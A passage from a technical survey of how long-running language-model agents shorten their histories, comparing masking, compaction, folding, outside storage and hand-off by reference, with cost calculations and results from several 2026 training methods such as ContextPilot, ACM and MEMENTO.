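A recursive language model keeps the user's long input outside its context window, but its own history still grows with every turn. Any agent that runs long enough has this problem. Either a person or the model must decide what to remove from the history, when, and whether the agent can get it back. Most harnesses use fixed rules for this, but several systems from 2026 leave more of these decisions to the model.

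### Five ways to shorten a history

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | old tool results | a short placeholder for each | the contents, unless the agent runs the tool again |
| Compaction | the whole history | one summary | whatever the summary leaves out |
| Folding | the steps of one finished subtask | a note of the outcome | how the agent got there |
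| Storing outside | any block of text | a label and the location of an exact copy | nothing, if the model thinks to look |
| Handing over by reference | the whole history | a new call with a variable that holds it | nothing, but the new call has to search for details |

Masking changes the context least. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes software that clears the oldest tool results once a conversation passes a set length, leaving placeholder text to signal the removal to Claude. By default, it keeps the requests that produced those results. An agent can reopen a file whose contents were cleared, but it may not be able to recover search results from a website that has since changed.

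Compaction usually depends on a scaffolding prompt. OpenAI's Codex sends the entire history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and Google's Gemini CLI asks for a summary with a set structure. Claude Code continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic advises developers to tune the summarising prompt by hand on difficult runs, first to capture everything relevant and then to cut what is superfluous.

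Folding applies to one branch of the work. An agent might take thirty steps to find out why a test fails, then replace those steps with a sentence naming the faulty line, leaving everything before the branch unchanged.

An agent can also store text outside its context window, as exact copies or as notes, but this text is useful only if the model retrieves it. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept tallies and maps in its notes without being prompted on how to organise them, and it reread them after each reset.

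*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a limit on methods that keep no copy of the history outside the context window. Suppose a history contains N blocks of k random bits each, the window has room for B bits, and a later question asks for one randomly chosen block exactly. The chance of a correct answer is at most B/(Nk) + 1/k. With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000 bits, that is about 10%. An agent that keeps exact copies outside the window can always answer if the block labels and one block fit in the window. Real histories are repetitive, and a model can often guess which parts will matter, so a good summary should do much better than this limit suggests. The proof applies best to details such as order numbers, which can't be reconstructed from a summary.

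### Why fewer tokens can cost more

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its history. If the harness removes nothing, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 400,000 at the last. Over all 200 steps, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 40.2 million tokens.

Now suppose the harness compacts the history to 4,000 tokens after every 50 steps. The first 50 steps use 2.55 million tokens. Each of the three later stretches uses 2.75 million, because the model also rereads the summary at every step, which adds 200,000. The total falls to 10.8 million, or about 11.1 million with the three calls that write the summaries.

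Prompt caching makes the reduction in the bill smaller, because the discount applies only to the part of the new input that matches the previous input from the first token onwards. If the harness changes something near the beginning, everything after the change is billed as new input.

The table applies this to the 200-step agent, using the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 listed in *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026). Per million tokens, these are $5 to write new text to the cache, $0.20 to read cached text, and $20 for output. The costs cover the history and the summaries, and treat placeholders as having no length.

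| Policy | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40.2 million | $9.96 |
| Compact to 4,000 tokens every 50 steps | 11.1 million | $4.44 |
| Every 50 steps, mask all but the latest ten steps | 13.2 million | $4.85 |
| At every step, mask all but the latest ten steps | 3.9 million | $19.12 |

The last policy costs the most even though it uses the fewest input tokens, because each time it masks an old result, the provider has to process the ten steps after that result again. Even if the agent skipped the cache and paid the ordinary input price of $4 per million tokens, the run would cost $15.64.

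Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect in real runs. Claude Code read 7.1 million tokens per task and a simple ReAct agent read 3.5 million, but Claude Code cost less ($1.05 against $1.26). Claude Code got 93% of its input from the cache, while the ReAct agent, which kept cutting off old text, got 37%.

### Choosing the moment

Most harnesses follow a human-written rule that compacts the history when it reaches a set size. Codex has a threshold for each model. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 90% of the context window by default and can warn the model to save notes first, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic also lets developers write their own rule in code, for example to compact after every few support tickets.

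Without any such rule, an agent with a small context window may run out of room. *MedicalHarness* (2026) limited models to less than their full windows and switched off summaries. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's history then overflowed in 67 of 72 runs on one set of medical tasks, and its average outcome score fell by 0.39.

A threshold can also be too high to help. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a 56,320-token window on 25 long tasks, twice each. With a threshold of 24,000 tokens, compaction ran in 20 of 50 sessions and raised the success rate on long tasks by 13.9 points. With a threshold of 48,000, it ran in only four, because most sessions ended when a single burst of reasoning used up the remaining space.

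Compacting at fixed intervals avoids that problem but may interrupt the work. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research task in which a scheduled summary erased four facts the agent had already verified. The paper argues that a high threshold fails in the opposite way, by leaving old errors in the history for many steps.

A model can detect when a subtask has ended, so it might choose a better moment to compact its context than a fixed rule would. But its choice depends heavily on the prompt. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested agents with and without an instruction to consider compacting only when 85% of their token budget was in use. Removing the instruction moved Kimi's median first compaction from about 84% of the budget to 29%, and DeepSeek's from 83% to 40%. Claude Opus almost never compacted with the instruction but did so regularly without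 it, first at a median of 16%. GPT's behavior changed less.

The paper calls this early compaction "context anxiety", the phrase Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5's tendency to rush its work. Early compaction can still be useful. With a 32,000-token budget, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer tokens in total when it chose when to compact. But the paper warns that keeping less context can have drawbacks.

### CTXAgent's paragraph of guidance

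Busch and colleagues built CTXAgent to test what they call "self-controlled" context management. It gives the model one tool that replaces most of the history with a summary the model has written, and another that replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. A single paragraph, the same for every model and task, explains how to use them. The paragraph tells the model to:

- avoid rewriting the history after every step, because that loses the cache savings;
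- compact at the end of a substantial piece of work;
- include the goal, decisions and reasons, changed files, results and open issues in the summary;
- keep the user's facts and standing instructions.

The harness also reminds the model to review its context after 25 rounds of tool use or 20,000 new tokens, and masks old results by age as a fallback. The model makes the final decision, but it follows a hand-written policy on when to compact and what to keep.

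Busch and colleagues ran seven models through three sessions of 101 to 115 turns. Each session mixed programming exercises and scientific coding problems with facts to remember and rules to follow in every reply. The table compares runs with the context tools to runs in the same harness that kept everything in context. The last column shows how many of 80 scientific coding steps each model solved.

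| Model | Compactions per session | Cost per session, without and with tools | Steps solved, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.7 | $8.37, $4.80 | 80, 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.7 | $7.30, $5.03 | 72, 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | $60.39, $31.61 | 76, 71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7, plus many small edits | $19.14, $19.46 | 69, 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0, all in one session | $5.37, $4.50 | 73, 65 |
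| Claude Haiku 5.5 | none | $2.72, $2.71 | 49, 50 |
| Muse Wonder | none | $14.35, $17.16 | 56, 53 |

Given the same paragraph of guidance, Opus compacted at the ends of tasks, as the guidance recommends, while Haiku and Muse Wonder never used the compaction tool in these sessions.

Prices explain much of the contrast between Astra and Fable. Cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input for Astra but only a fortieth as much for Fable, so shortening the history saves far more with Astra. If the ratio were a twentieth for both, the savings would be 26% for Astra and 17% for Fable. The best time to compact therefore depends partly on prices, which the paragraph doesn't give the model.

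The facts survived in every run with the tools. This is encouraging, but it means the test was too easy to show where summaries lose information. The coding results are harder to interpret because there were only three sessions per model. On a harder set of sessions, the tools raised Opus's score from 35 to 39 of 51 problems but lowered Fable's from 35 to 31.

Opus also cost 34% less in CTXAgent than in Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, and was about as successful. Sol cost 16% more in CTXAgent than in Codex. It wrote such long summaries that in one 212-turn session it produced five times as much output as in Codex and cost $26.29 instead of $12.14.

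None of these comparisons fully isolates the value of the model's judgement. Opus typically compacted at about 72,000 tokens, while Claude Code did so at about 168,000. A fixed threshold of 72,000 in CTXAgent might have saved just as much money, but Busch and colleagues didn't test one.

### Showing a model the state of its context

A model that manages its own context must be able to estimate how much space each part takes up. When Xu and colleagues asked four models to estimate the length of their own transcripts, the median errors ranged from 43% to 84%. They call the missing ability "proprioception", after the body's sense of its own position.

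The VISTA system divides the history into numbered blocks and shows the model a dashboard with each block's size, age and status, along with the remaining budget. The model can move a block to outside storage, leaving a short summary and a file path in its place, and later read the exact text like any other file. If the history exceeds the budget, the harness disables all other tools until the model has made room.

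Knowing the size of each block can help a model choose which ones to move out of its context window. Suppose a window is 20,000 tokens over budget and contains 100 blocks. One has 20,000 tokens and is no longer needed, and the other 99 have 2,000 tokens each and will be needed later. A model that knows the sizes can free enough space by storing only the large block. If it picks blocks at random instead, it will store about 9.5 blocks on average that it will have to fetch again.

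Xu and colleagues prove a general lower bound. There are n blocks, one of them κ times the size of each of the others, and the model has I bits of information about which block is the large one. On average, it will store at least κ × (1 − (I + 1)/log₂((n − κ)/κ)) useful blocks. In the example, where n is 100 and κ is 10, the bound is 6.8 blocks with no information and 3.7 with one bit.

The tests compared VISTA with other ways of handling an agent's history on three benchmarks. One of them, LOCA-Bench, has 75 office-style tasks, such as sorting email and filling in spreadsheets, with large amounts of distracting material. Gemini-3-Flash attempted these tasks with a 128,000-token budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was used for the other two benchmarks, with a window of 12,000 tokens.

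| Method | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off old text | 22.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Mask old results | 28.0% | 38.0% | 61.8% |
| Summarise | 29.3% | 49.3% | 67.9% |
| Fold finished branches | 34.7% | 43.3% | 64.8% |
| Store outside by a fixed rule | 44.0% | 45.3% | 63.6% |
| Model chooses what to store, no dashboard | 37.3% | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| Model chooses what to store, with dashboard | 50.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% |

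With the dashboard, the model's choices beat the fixed rule on all three benchmarks. Without it, they still won on two but lost on LOCA-Bench. The dashboard's 13-point effect on LOCA-Bench amounts to ten tasks, with one run each, so that result alone could be partly luck. But the dashboard also helped on the other two benchmarks, and the model's behaviour on LOCA-Bench suggests the effect is real. The model stored text 255 times and retrieved it only 57 times without the dashboard, but stored text 69 times and retrieved it 105 times with it.

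Storage and the dashboard mattered much less when tasks contained little material. With 8,000 tokens in each LOCA-Bench task, VISTA scored 86.7% and the simple ReAct agent scored 84.0%.

VISTA also gives the model written criteria for when to manage its context. Rewording the storage tool's description changed the results very little, but Xu and colleagues didn't test the dashboard without any criteria. Their results show that a model needs facts about its context, but it's unclear whether it also needs the criteria.

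### Handing the whole history to a new call

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, an agent framework whose designers include two of the RLM's inventors. JAZ keeps the agent's instructions and history in variables, as well as the user's input. An agent that runs out of context space can therefore start a new call and pass it these variables by name, without copying their contents. The new call sees a shortened view of them and can search the rest with code.

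The test used StuLife, a simulated year at university with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of the 939 graded tasks, 207 depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. A run takes thousands of model calls and fills the context window many times over. All the agents used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

JAZ's closest baseline was an agent that could also write code and launch sub-agents, but whose instructions and history were not variables. Its prompts otherwise matched JAZ's wherever possible. The other baseline was Letta, software based on MemGPT, a 2023 design that keeps recent messages in the context window and provides a search tool for older ones.

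| Agent | All graded tasks | Tasks needing distant recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent for each task, no memory | 52.5% | 24.8% | $4.40 |
| Agent with sub-agents | 63.3% | 38.5% | $13.80 |
| Letta, less searching | 71.0% | 61.5% | $45.10 |
| Letta, more searching | 72.8% | 66.6% | $93.80 |
| JAZ | 74.1% | 72.5% | $15.60 |

The 34-point gap between JAZ and the agent with sub-agents is strong evidence for passing history by reference. Over six runs each, JAZ's worst score on distant recall (68.1%) was higher than the other agent's best (57.0%).

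One exam question shows how the difference arose. Answering it required an invented mathematical rule from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. In one JAZ run, the agent had handed over its work 65 times by the time it reached this question. It searched the accumulated history for the names in the question, found the lecture and answered correctly.

The agent with sub-agents had to retype its instructions at each handover. Although prompted to copy them word for word, it shortened them. By the seventeenth agent in the chain, only one line about recalling lectures remained, and the agent stopped recording its history. The thirty-first agent answered using ordinary mathematics, which was wrong in StuLife's fictional world.

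The comparison with Letta is less reliable. Li and colleagues had to change how Letta received its tasks because its search tool didn't cover tool results. All but one of the prompts they tried made Letta search endlessly for a missing task description, and in the second set-up they got around this by forcing it to move on. A team more familiar with Letta might have got better results from it. JAZ also led by only 1.3 points across all graded tasks.

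JAZ also had detailed guidance. When the context window was 70% full, the harness inserted a warning to delegate all remaining work, with a code template to "follow exactly". The template passed on the instructions, the full history, a summary and the next steps. A separate prompt covered when to search the old history, with code for doing so and an instruction to wait for the results before acting. In the one JAZ run that got the exam question wrong, the agent had searched and answered in the same turn.

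The second experiment used AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. GPT-5.4 assigned 417 tasks to GPT-5.4 nano in batches, read the histories of failed attempts, and revised the instructions and tools for the next batch. Because each history was stored as a variable, the smaller model could return it without writing it out again.

JAZ completed 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 71.1% for the agent with sub-agents and 67.5% for GPT-5.4 nano working on each task separately. ACE, a specialised system for improving prompts, scored between 69.9% and 74.9% at a higher cost. JAZ's six runs ranged from 64.5% to 79.6%, so its 3-point lead over the agent with sub-agents could easily be due to chance. The evidence that JAZ improves memory is much stronger than the evidence that it improves learning from mistakes.

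AppWorld also provides an example of harmful hand-written guidance. The benchmark's own agent had a 370-line prompt that included advice about the apps, but it completed only 48.2% of tasks. Most of its deficit came from an unclear rule about what to submit when a task required an action but no answer. In about 15% of cases, the agent did the work correctly but failed because it submitted a report.

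### Less scaffolding, or scaffolding in a new place?

| System | When to act | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | fixed threshold | the model's summary, from a fixed prompt |
| CTXAgent | the model decides, with written advice and reminders | the model's summary, from a written list of contents |
| VISTA | the model decides, with written criteria, until it reaches the budget | the model's selection, with exact copies outside |
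| JAZ, on StuLife | fixed warning at 70% full | the whole history, through a code template |

Li and colleagues say JAZ does with prompts alone what other agents need specialised software to do. This simplifies the agent, because the same few hundred words replace a memory system and could apply to other long tasks. But much of the guidance has moved from code into a prompt, the reverse of what happens when a developer shortens a prompt by writing its rules into the harness. On StuLife, the model had less control over when to hand over its work than Opus had in CTXAgent.

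A stronger model might not need the template. One way to test this would be to keep JAZ's variables but reduce the warning in stages, first to a statement of how full the window is, then to nothing. A similar test of CTXAgent would keep the tools and delete the paragraph. Neither team reports such a test. Earlier work gives some reason to doubt that models would manage without prompting. Busch and colleagues note that open-weight models with a compaction tool didn't recognise when their context had deteriorated unless they were prompted. Li and colleagues suggest training models inside a minimal harness like JAZ, so that they learn to build these routines themselves.

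## Training a model to manage its own context

A model that has tools for managing its context may not use them. *ACM* (Li, Ming et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.5 one tool that compacts its history and another that searches the stored original, and the model almost never called either. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2026) told GPT-5.5 to save notes before its small context window filled up. The model saved none on a test set of 337 questions, so it lost its findings whenever the harness cleared the history. Both teams concluded that models have to be trained to manage their context.

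### Edits as actions

At each step t, an agent normally appends the model's action aₜ and its result oₜ to the context cₜ, so the next context is cₜ + aₜ + oₜ. When the action edits earlier text, for example by deleting or summarizing it, the next context is F(cₜ, aₜ) + aₜ + oₜ, where F(cₜ, aₜ) is the edited version of cₜ that every later action depends on.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model usually gets one reward at the end of the run, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes it hard to work out which actions led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Qwen3-Coder-Next takes an average of 154 turns per problem on one set of coding tasks. If an agent deletes an error message at turn 20, needs it at turn 150 and fails, the reward of 0 applies equally to all its actions.

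Averaging over many runs eventually separates good edits from bad ones, but slowly. Suppose a certain kind of deletion lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 385 runs with the deletion and 385 without.

Training on the final reward alone can also encourage poor context management and discourage good context management. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPilot*, describe two runs where it would. In one, the agent searched repeatedly without taking notes or deleting anything, and answered correctly. In the other, it took notes, updated them, deleted what it no longer needed and reread the notes at the end, but named the wrong guitarist.

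### The first trained systems

Several systems from 2025 trained models to work with a shortened history. MemAgent reads a document in segments and overwrites a fixed-length memory after each one. RL teaches it what to keep, but the harness decides when it updates the memory. ReSum summarises a search agent's history when that history approaches a token limit. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) reports that ReSum trains the agent to continue from a summary but does not train the model that writes the summaries. Context-Folding uses RL to teach the agent itself to fold parts of its history, and SUPO trains an agent's summaries and actions together.

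SUPO still gives every summary in a run the same final reward. Much of the work in 2026 has focused on assigning credit to context edits more precisely, or on letting the model choose when to make them.

### ContextPilot, step by step

ContextPilot gives a model 17 tools for planning, searching a long text, keeping notes and shortening its history. Training begins with imitation of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which answers questions about novels in a harness full of hand-written help. For example, the harness reminds the larger model to read a passage after finding it, and leaves only the clean-up tools available when the context gets too long. Pan and colleagues then remove the hints and failed tool calls from the records, and train the smaller model on the 3,068 runs that pass their checks.

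RL follows. For each question:

1. The model makes eight attempts.
2. The training software cuts each run at its edits. A run with M edits becomes M + 1 snapshots.
3. The software returns to the edits that seem to matter most and lets the model continue from there in new ways, until it has 128 snapshots.
4. It scores every snapshot and adjusts the model towards the better ones.

If a 30-step run has edits at steps 10 and 20, the first snapshot contains steps 1 to 10. The second contains whatever the first edit left, plus steps 11 to 20, and the third contains whatever the second edit left, plus steps 21 to 30. Each snapshot holds the text the model had when it acted. Training on the full transcript instead would teach the model to act on text it had already deleted. Training skips any output that appeared in an earlier snapshot, so no step counts twice.

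The usual way to score snapshots is the group-relative advantage, which compares attempts at the same question:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful runs get an advantage of +1 and the failed runs get −1. If a failed run has two edits, all three of its snapshots get −1, even if the first edit was excellent and only the second lost something important.

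ContextPilot instead scores a snapshot by the average reward of every run that passes through it. Suppose the software returns to the point just before the failed run's second edit and continues from there three more times, making one edit each time, and two of these continuations succeed. There are now nine snapshots, and their scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Part of the run | Average reward | Advantage |
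|---|---|---|
| Up to the first edit, shared by all four versions | 0.5 | 0 |
| The rest of the original run | 0 | −1.06 |
| The two continuations that succeeded | 1 | +1.06 |
| The continuation that failed | 0 | −1.06 |

The first edit is no longer penalized for mistakes in the second. Averaging also reduces noise. If continuations from a snapshot succeed half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single outcome but 0.18 for the average of eight independent continuations.

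To decide where to branch, the software adds the proportional change in the context's length to the change in the model's uncertainty about its next words. A deletion can shrink the context by at most 100%, but reading a passage into a nearly empty context can lengthen it by 200%. The software may therefore branch more often at early reads than at the deletions that are hardest to assess.

### How much the finer credit adds

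The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of questions about long texts. All the rows with tools use a 32,000-token window.

| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, 128,000-token window | 45.9 | 31.0 |
| Tools, no training | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| After imitation | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| With ordinary group-relative RL | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| With branching at selected edits | 67.4 | 59.3 |
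| With averaged credit as well | 69.4 | 61.0 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. It added 38 points for Qwen and 31 for Gemma, while RL added only 3.6 and 6.2 in total. Averaged credit contributed about 2 points for each model. It helped both models on all four benchmarks, so the effect is probably real.

ContextPilot also beat StateLM, an earlier trained system, by 3.6 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.1 with a 14-billion one. On web research, it led SUPO by an average of 2.0 points with one base model and 1.0 with another. Its input stayed at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per turn on one of these benchmarks, while an ordinary agent's grew to about 30,000. Pan and colleagues do not report the total cost.

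The small models needed the training, since the tools alone made both of them worse. But the large teacher model improved from 80.6 to 87.2 with the same tools and a prompt, despite having no extra training and a much smaller context window. Claude Opus also compacted its context sensibly in CTXAgent with one paragraph of guidance. GPT-5.5's failure to use such tools may therefore come more from its own tendencies than from a general limit on what prompted models can do.

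### Comparing a summary with what it replaced

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more immediate signal to the final reward. After a compaction, it calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose the agent's next actions if it could still see the full history. Replacing the history with a good summary should change these probabilities very little.

RECAP measures how much a summary changes the agent's choices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, an agent choosing between two files might open the right one 90% of the time with the full history, 50% of the time after a poor summary, and 85% after a good one. The divergence is then 0.51 for the poor summary and 0.01 for the good one. RECAP adds up these values until the next compaction or the end of the run, and rewards summaries with a low total. It also trains the agent's later actions towards those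 it would have chosen with the full history.

With Qwen3.5-4B and a 32,000-token limit, RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than RL with only the final reward. It needs no additional runs, but its added signal treats the agent's behaviour with the full history as correct. A summary that improves the agent's behaviour by leaving out a misleading result could therefore lose reward. The comparison also stops at the next compaction, so only the final reward can train the model to keep details that aren't needed until later.

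### ACM: learning when to compact

ACM avoids most of the credit problem by using a teacher that judges edits in hindsight. The student is Qwen3.5-9B and the teacher is again Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is given the correct answer. The student first attempts each task without context tools. The teacher finds a point where compaction would have helped, for example because the student kept repeating a search, and inserts a call to the compaction tool. The student also attempts the tasks with the tools, and the teacher replaces a premature compaction with a step that runs a new search, opens a document or gives a final answer. After either correction, the student continues from the corrected step.

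Training uses distillation. For each token the student model wrote, it learns to match the teacher model's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, so it gets guidance at each step instead of a single reward at the end.

The baselines below include ACON, which compacts at a fixed threshold into a structured summary. All rows use Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
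|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 57.0% | 36.7% | 48.9% |
| ReSum | 60.8% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| ACON | 61.4% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| ACM tools, no training | 63.5% | 40.5% | 50.8% |
| ACM after training | 72.7% | 42.5% | 53.0% |

Training helped most on BrowseComp-Plus, and the student model's training data included other questions from that benchmark. On DeepSearchQA, which was not used in training, about two thirds of the total gain came from the tools rather than from training.

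The trained agent's largest context was 11–15% smaller than the ordinary agent's, but it didn't necessarily cost less to run. On BrowseComp-Plus it made 46 tool calls per question instead of 20, and each compaction or search of the archive needed another model call. Li, Ming and colleagues don't report the total cost.

They also found that copying a stronger model's successful runs is a poor way to teach this skill. After training on GPT-5.5's runs, the student scored 62.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly below its score without any training. GPT-5.5 solves many of these tasks without compacting, so its runs contain few examples of compaction. Very small models tend to stop before they need to compact. Qwen3-4B usually made one search and then guessed, with more than 80% of its window still empty. In one run it reasoned that it had room for more searches, then decided it couldn't do real ones.

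### MEMENTO: learning to write notes

MEMENTO trains Qwen3-8B to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens with a context window of about 20,000 tokens. The agent can search the book, read selected lines and save notes. When the window fills during training, the agent continues in a fresh one that contains only the question and its notes. At test time, the harness instead folds the history, keeping the question, the notes and the steps since the latest note. Folding scored 66.3%, compared with 65.4% for a fresh window, and used 5% fewer tokens.

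The training again starts with imitation. GLM-5.3 answers questions about books, then reads each record and inserts the notes it should have taken. Next comes RL, in which every window in a run shares the same advantage. The RL stage rewards correct answers and notes that follow hand-written rules. For example, every window except the last must contain a note, no window may begin with a note, and no two notes may share more than 80% of their words.

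The two stages worked best together. With folding, imitation alone scored 42.4%, RL alone 57.5%, and both together 66.3%. When RL started without examples, the model almost stopped compacting within 20 steps. It rarely wrote a useful note by chance, so RL had little to reinforce.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost of 4,708 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.9% | $37 |
| MEMENTO without retries | 66.3% | $29 |
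| MEMENTO, retrying uncertain answers | 67.8% | $48 |
| GLM-5.3 in the same harness | 69.3% | $448 |
| GLM-5.3 with the book in its window | 74.3% | $1,270 |

GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% in this harness, mostly because it rarely gave its answer in the required format. With that corrected, it scored 57.1% on a sample of at most 100 questions per benchmark.

MEMENTO is far cheaper to run than GLM-5.3, but it first had to be trained. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used about 1,025 GPU-hours for the two training stages, or $8,200 at the rate behind their other figures. In the same harness, MEMENTO would save that much over GLM-5.3 after nearly 100,000 questions, not counting the cost of GLM-5.3's examples.

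Managing context accounts for less than half of the accuracy gain. With a single window and no chance to continue from notes, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.6% to 58.6%, presumably because the model learned to search books and answer in the right format. Folding then added 8.3 points. Without retries, the agent used about 14,000 tokens per question, which usually fits in one window. After the early stages of RL, it restarted only about once every six or seven training runs. MEMENTO shows that a small model can learn to take notes, but provides little evidence about work that fills dozens of windows.

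### AdaCoM: a trained manager for an unchanged agent

Developers can't retrain a closed model, so *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a second, smaller model to edit the agent's context before each step. In this system, AdaCoM, the manager is Qwen3-4B, which can rewrite, merge or delete any message, or leave the context unchanged. *TRACER* (2026) also leaves the agent unchanged, but learns how much of each tool result to keep by predicting the consequences of dropping it.

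AdaCoM adds small rewards and penalties for individual edits to the context. If the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, the edit between the two calls loses reward, because it probably removed or obscured the result. An edit gains reward if the agent's next search finds a document that the benchmark marks as relevant. Without these signals, the score fell by 1.8 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.3 with Qwen3-Max. The signals reflect only an edit's immediate effects, so only the final reward can penalize damage that appears later.

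The table shows accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, averaged over three runs. The trained summariser is also a Qwen3-4B model, but it can only summarise. The last column shows how much context AdaCoM typically left for the agent.

| Agent | No manager | Untrained manager | Trained summariser | AdaCoM | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 17.6% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 |
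| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 28.0% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 21.1% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 21.3% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 |

Kimi gained the most. Without a manager, 43% of its steps repeated earlier tool calls, and AdaCoM learned to keep a record of what Kimi had already tried. GLM's gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance.

Yi and colleagues conclude that stronger agents benefit from keeping more of the original text, while weaker ones need more compression. The four agents rank in the same order on strength and on the amount of text kept, but that would happen by chance one time in 24, and DeepSeek and Kimi score nearly the same without a manager. Swapping managers between agents gives better evidence. A manager trained for one agent improved another in 23 of 28 pairings, and generally helped most when the two agents had similar scores without a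 manager.

AdaCoM requires an extra model call at every step, and its edits to earlier text reduce the savings from caching. Yi and colleagues don't measure the added cost. All four agents are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and a 4-billion-parameter manager might remove details that a stronger agent could have used.

### The instructions that remain

All four systems still receive hand-written guidance at test time.

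| System | What the model learns | What people still write |
|---|---|---|
| ContextPilot | which tools to use, and what to save or remove | an eight-step workflow for questions about documents, with rules such as cleaning up once two search results have accumulated |
| ACM | when to compact and when to search the archive | a description of when compaction helps, a separate prompt on what summaries must contain, and search advice for each benchmark |
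| MEMENTO | when to write notes and what to put in them | instructions to save 40 to 250 words on findings and remaining plans after making progress |
| AdaCoM | which messages to keep, rewrite or delete | general rules for editing, and a paragraph for each benchmark |

In AdaCoM's paragraph for BrowseComp-Plus, Yi and colleagues describe the agent's tools and call it critical to preserve the identifiers of important documents. In the paragraph for a second benchmark, based on Wikipedia, they instead specify how much detail to keep for different kinds of task. They overstate when they write that they don't explicitly tell AdaCoM what to record. Besides asking for document identifiers, they use the general prompt to tell the manager to preserve the task description and to make past actions clear if the agent repeats itself. These instructions closely match some of the behaviour they say it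 learned. The prompt alone can't explain the results, though, because the agents did worse on average with the untrained manager, which had the same editing tools, than with no manager.

People also wrote many of the rules that shaped the training. ACM's teacher received a list of signs that compaction was due, and ContextPilot's teacher received hints that the smaller model didn't. Once a model has learned such a rule, a developer may be able to leave it out of the prompt, and the model may learn to apply it more flexibly. But none of the four teams reports testing a trained model with a shorter prompt, so it's unclear how much of the guidance left in their prompts the models still need.

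### Training for compaction in production models

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, uses this kind of training in GLM-5.2, a released model with 750 billion parameters. Li, Hou and colleagues, some of whom were interns at Z.AI, report that the model's RL pipeline includes CompactionRL. When the context window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize its context, and RL uses the final result to train both the summary and the work that follows.

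To show that summaries matter, they kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changed only the model that summarised its history. The agent solved 50.5% of tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap between the best and worst results is only 13 of the 200 tasks sampled, so some of it may be due to chance.

Compaction splits a run into pieces, and CompactionRL also reduces each piece's credit for the final reward according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards. A simpler method would treat the reward as if it arrived at the end of every piece. If credit shrinks by 0.005% per token, a summary followed by 20,000 more tokens gets about 37% of the full amount. This accounts for when the reward actually arrives, but it weakens the training signal for early summaries, whose omissions may take longest to cause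 problems.

After RL, GLM-4.5-Air scored 6.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the pre-RL model did with compaction at test time. Some of that gain presumably comes from extra practice at coding. *AutoCompact* (2026) tested the effect of practice in its own trained coding agents, which choose when to compact. When the harness ignored a trained model's requests to compact, the model solved fewer tasks, so these agents' improvement didn't come from coding practice alone.

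Other companies also train models to work across compactions. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. *FOCUS* (2026) cites work by Cursor, the code editor company, as an example of training in which the model writes its own compactions.

In everyday use, though, the harness usually determines when the model writes a summary, as in Codex and Claude Code. GLM-5.2's training also used a fixed trigger. A model can become good at writing summaries on request without learning to recognise when it needs one. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, may be an example. In 12,000 trial runs for MEMENTO, it had a tool for saving notes at any time, but none of the runs contained notes that met the researchers' rules.

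## Training a model inside a recursive harness

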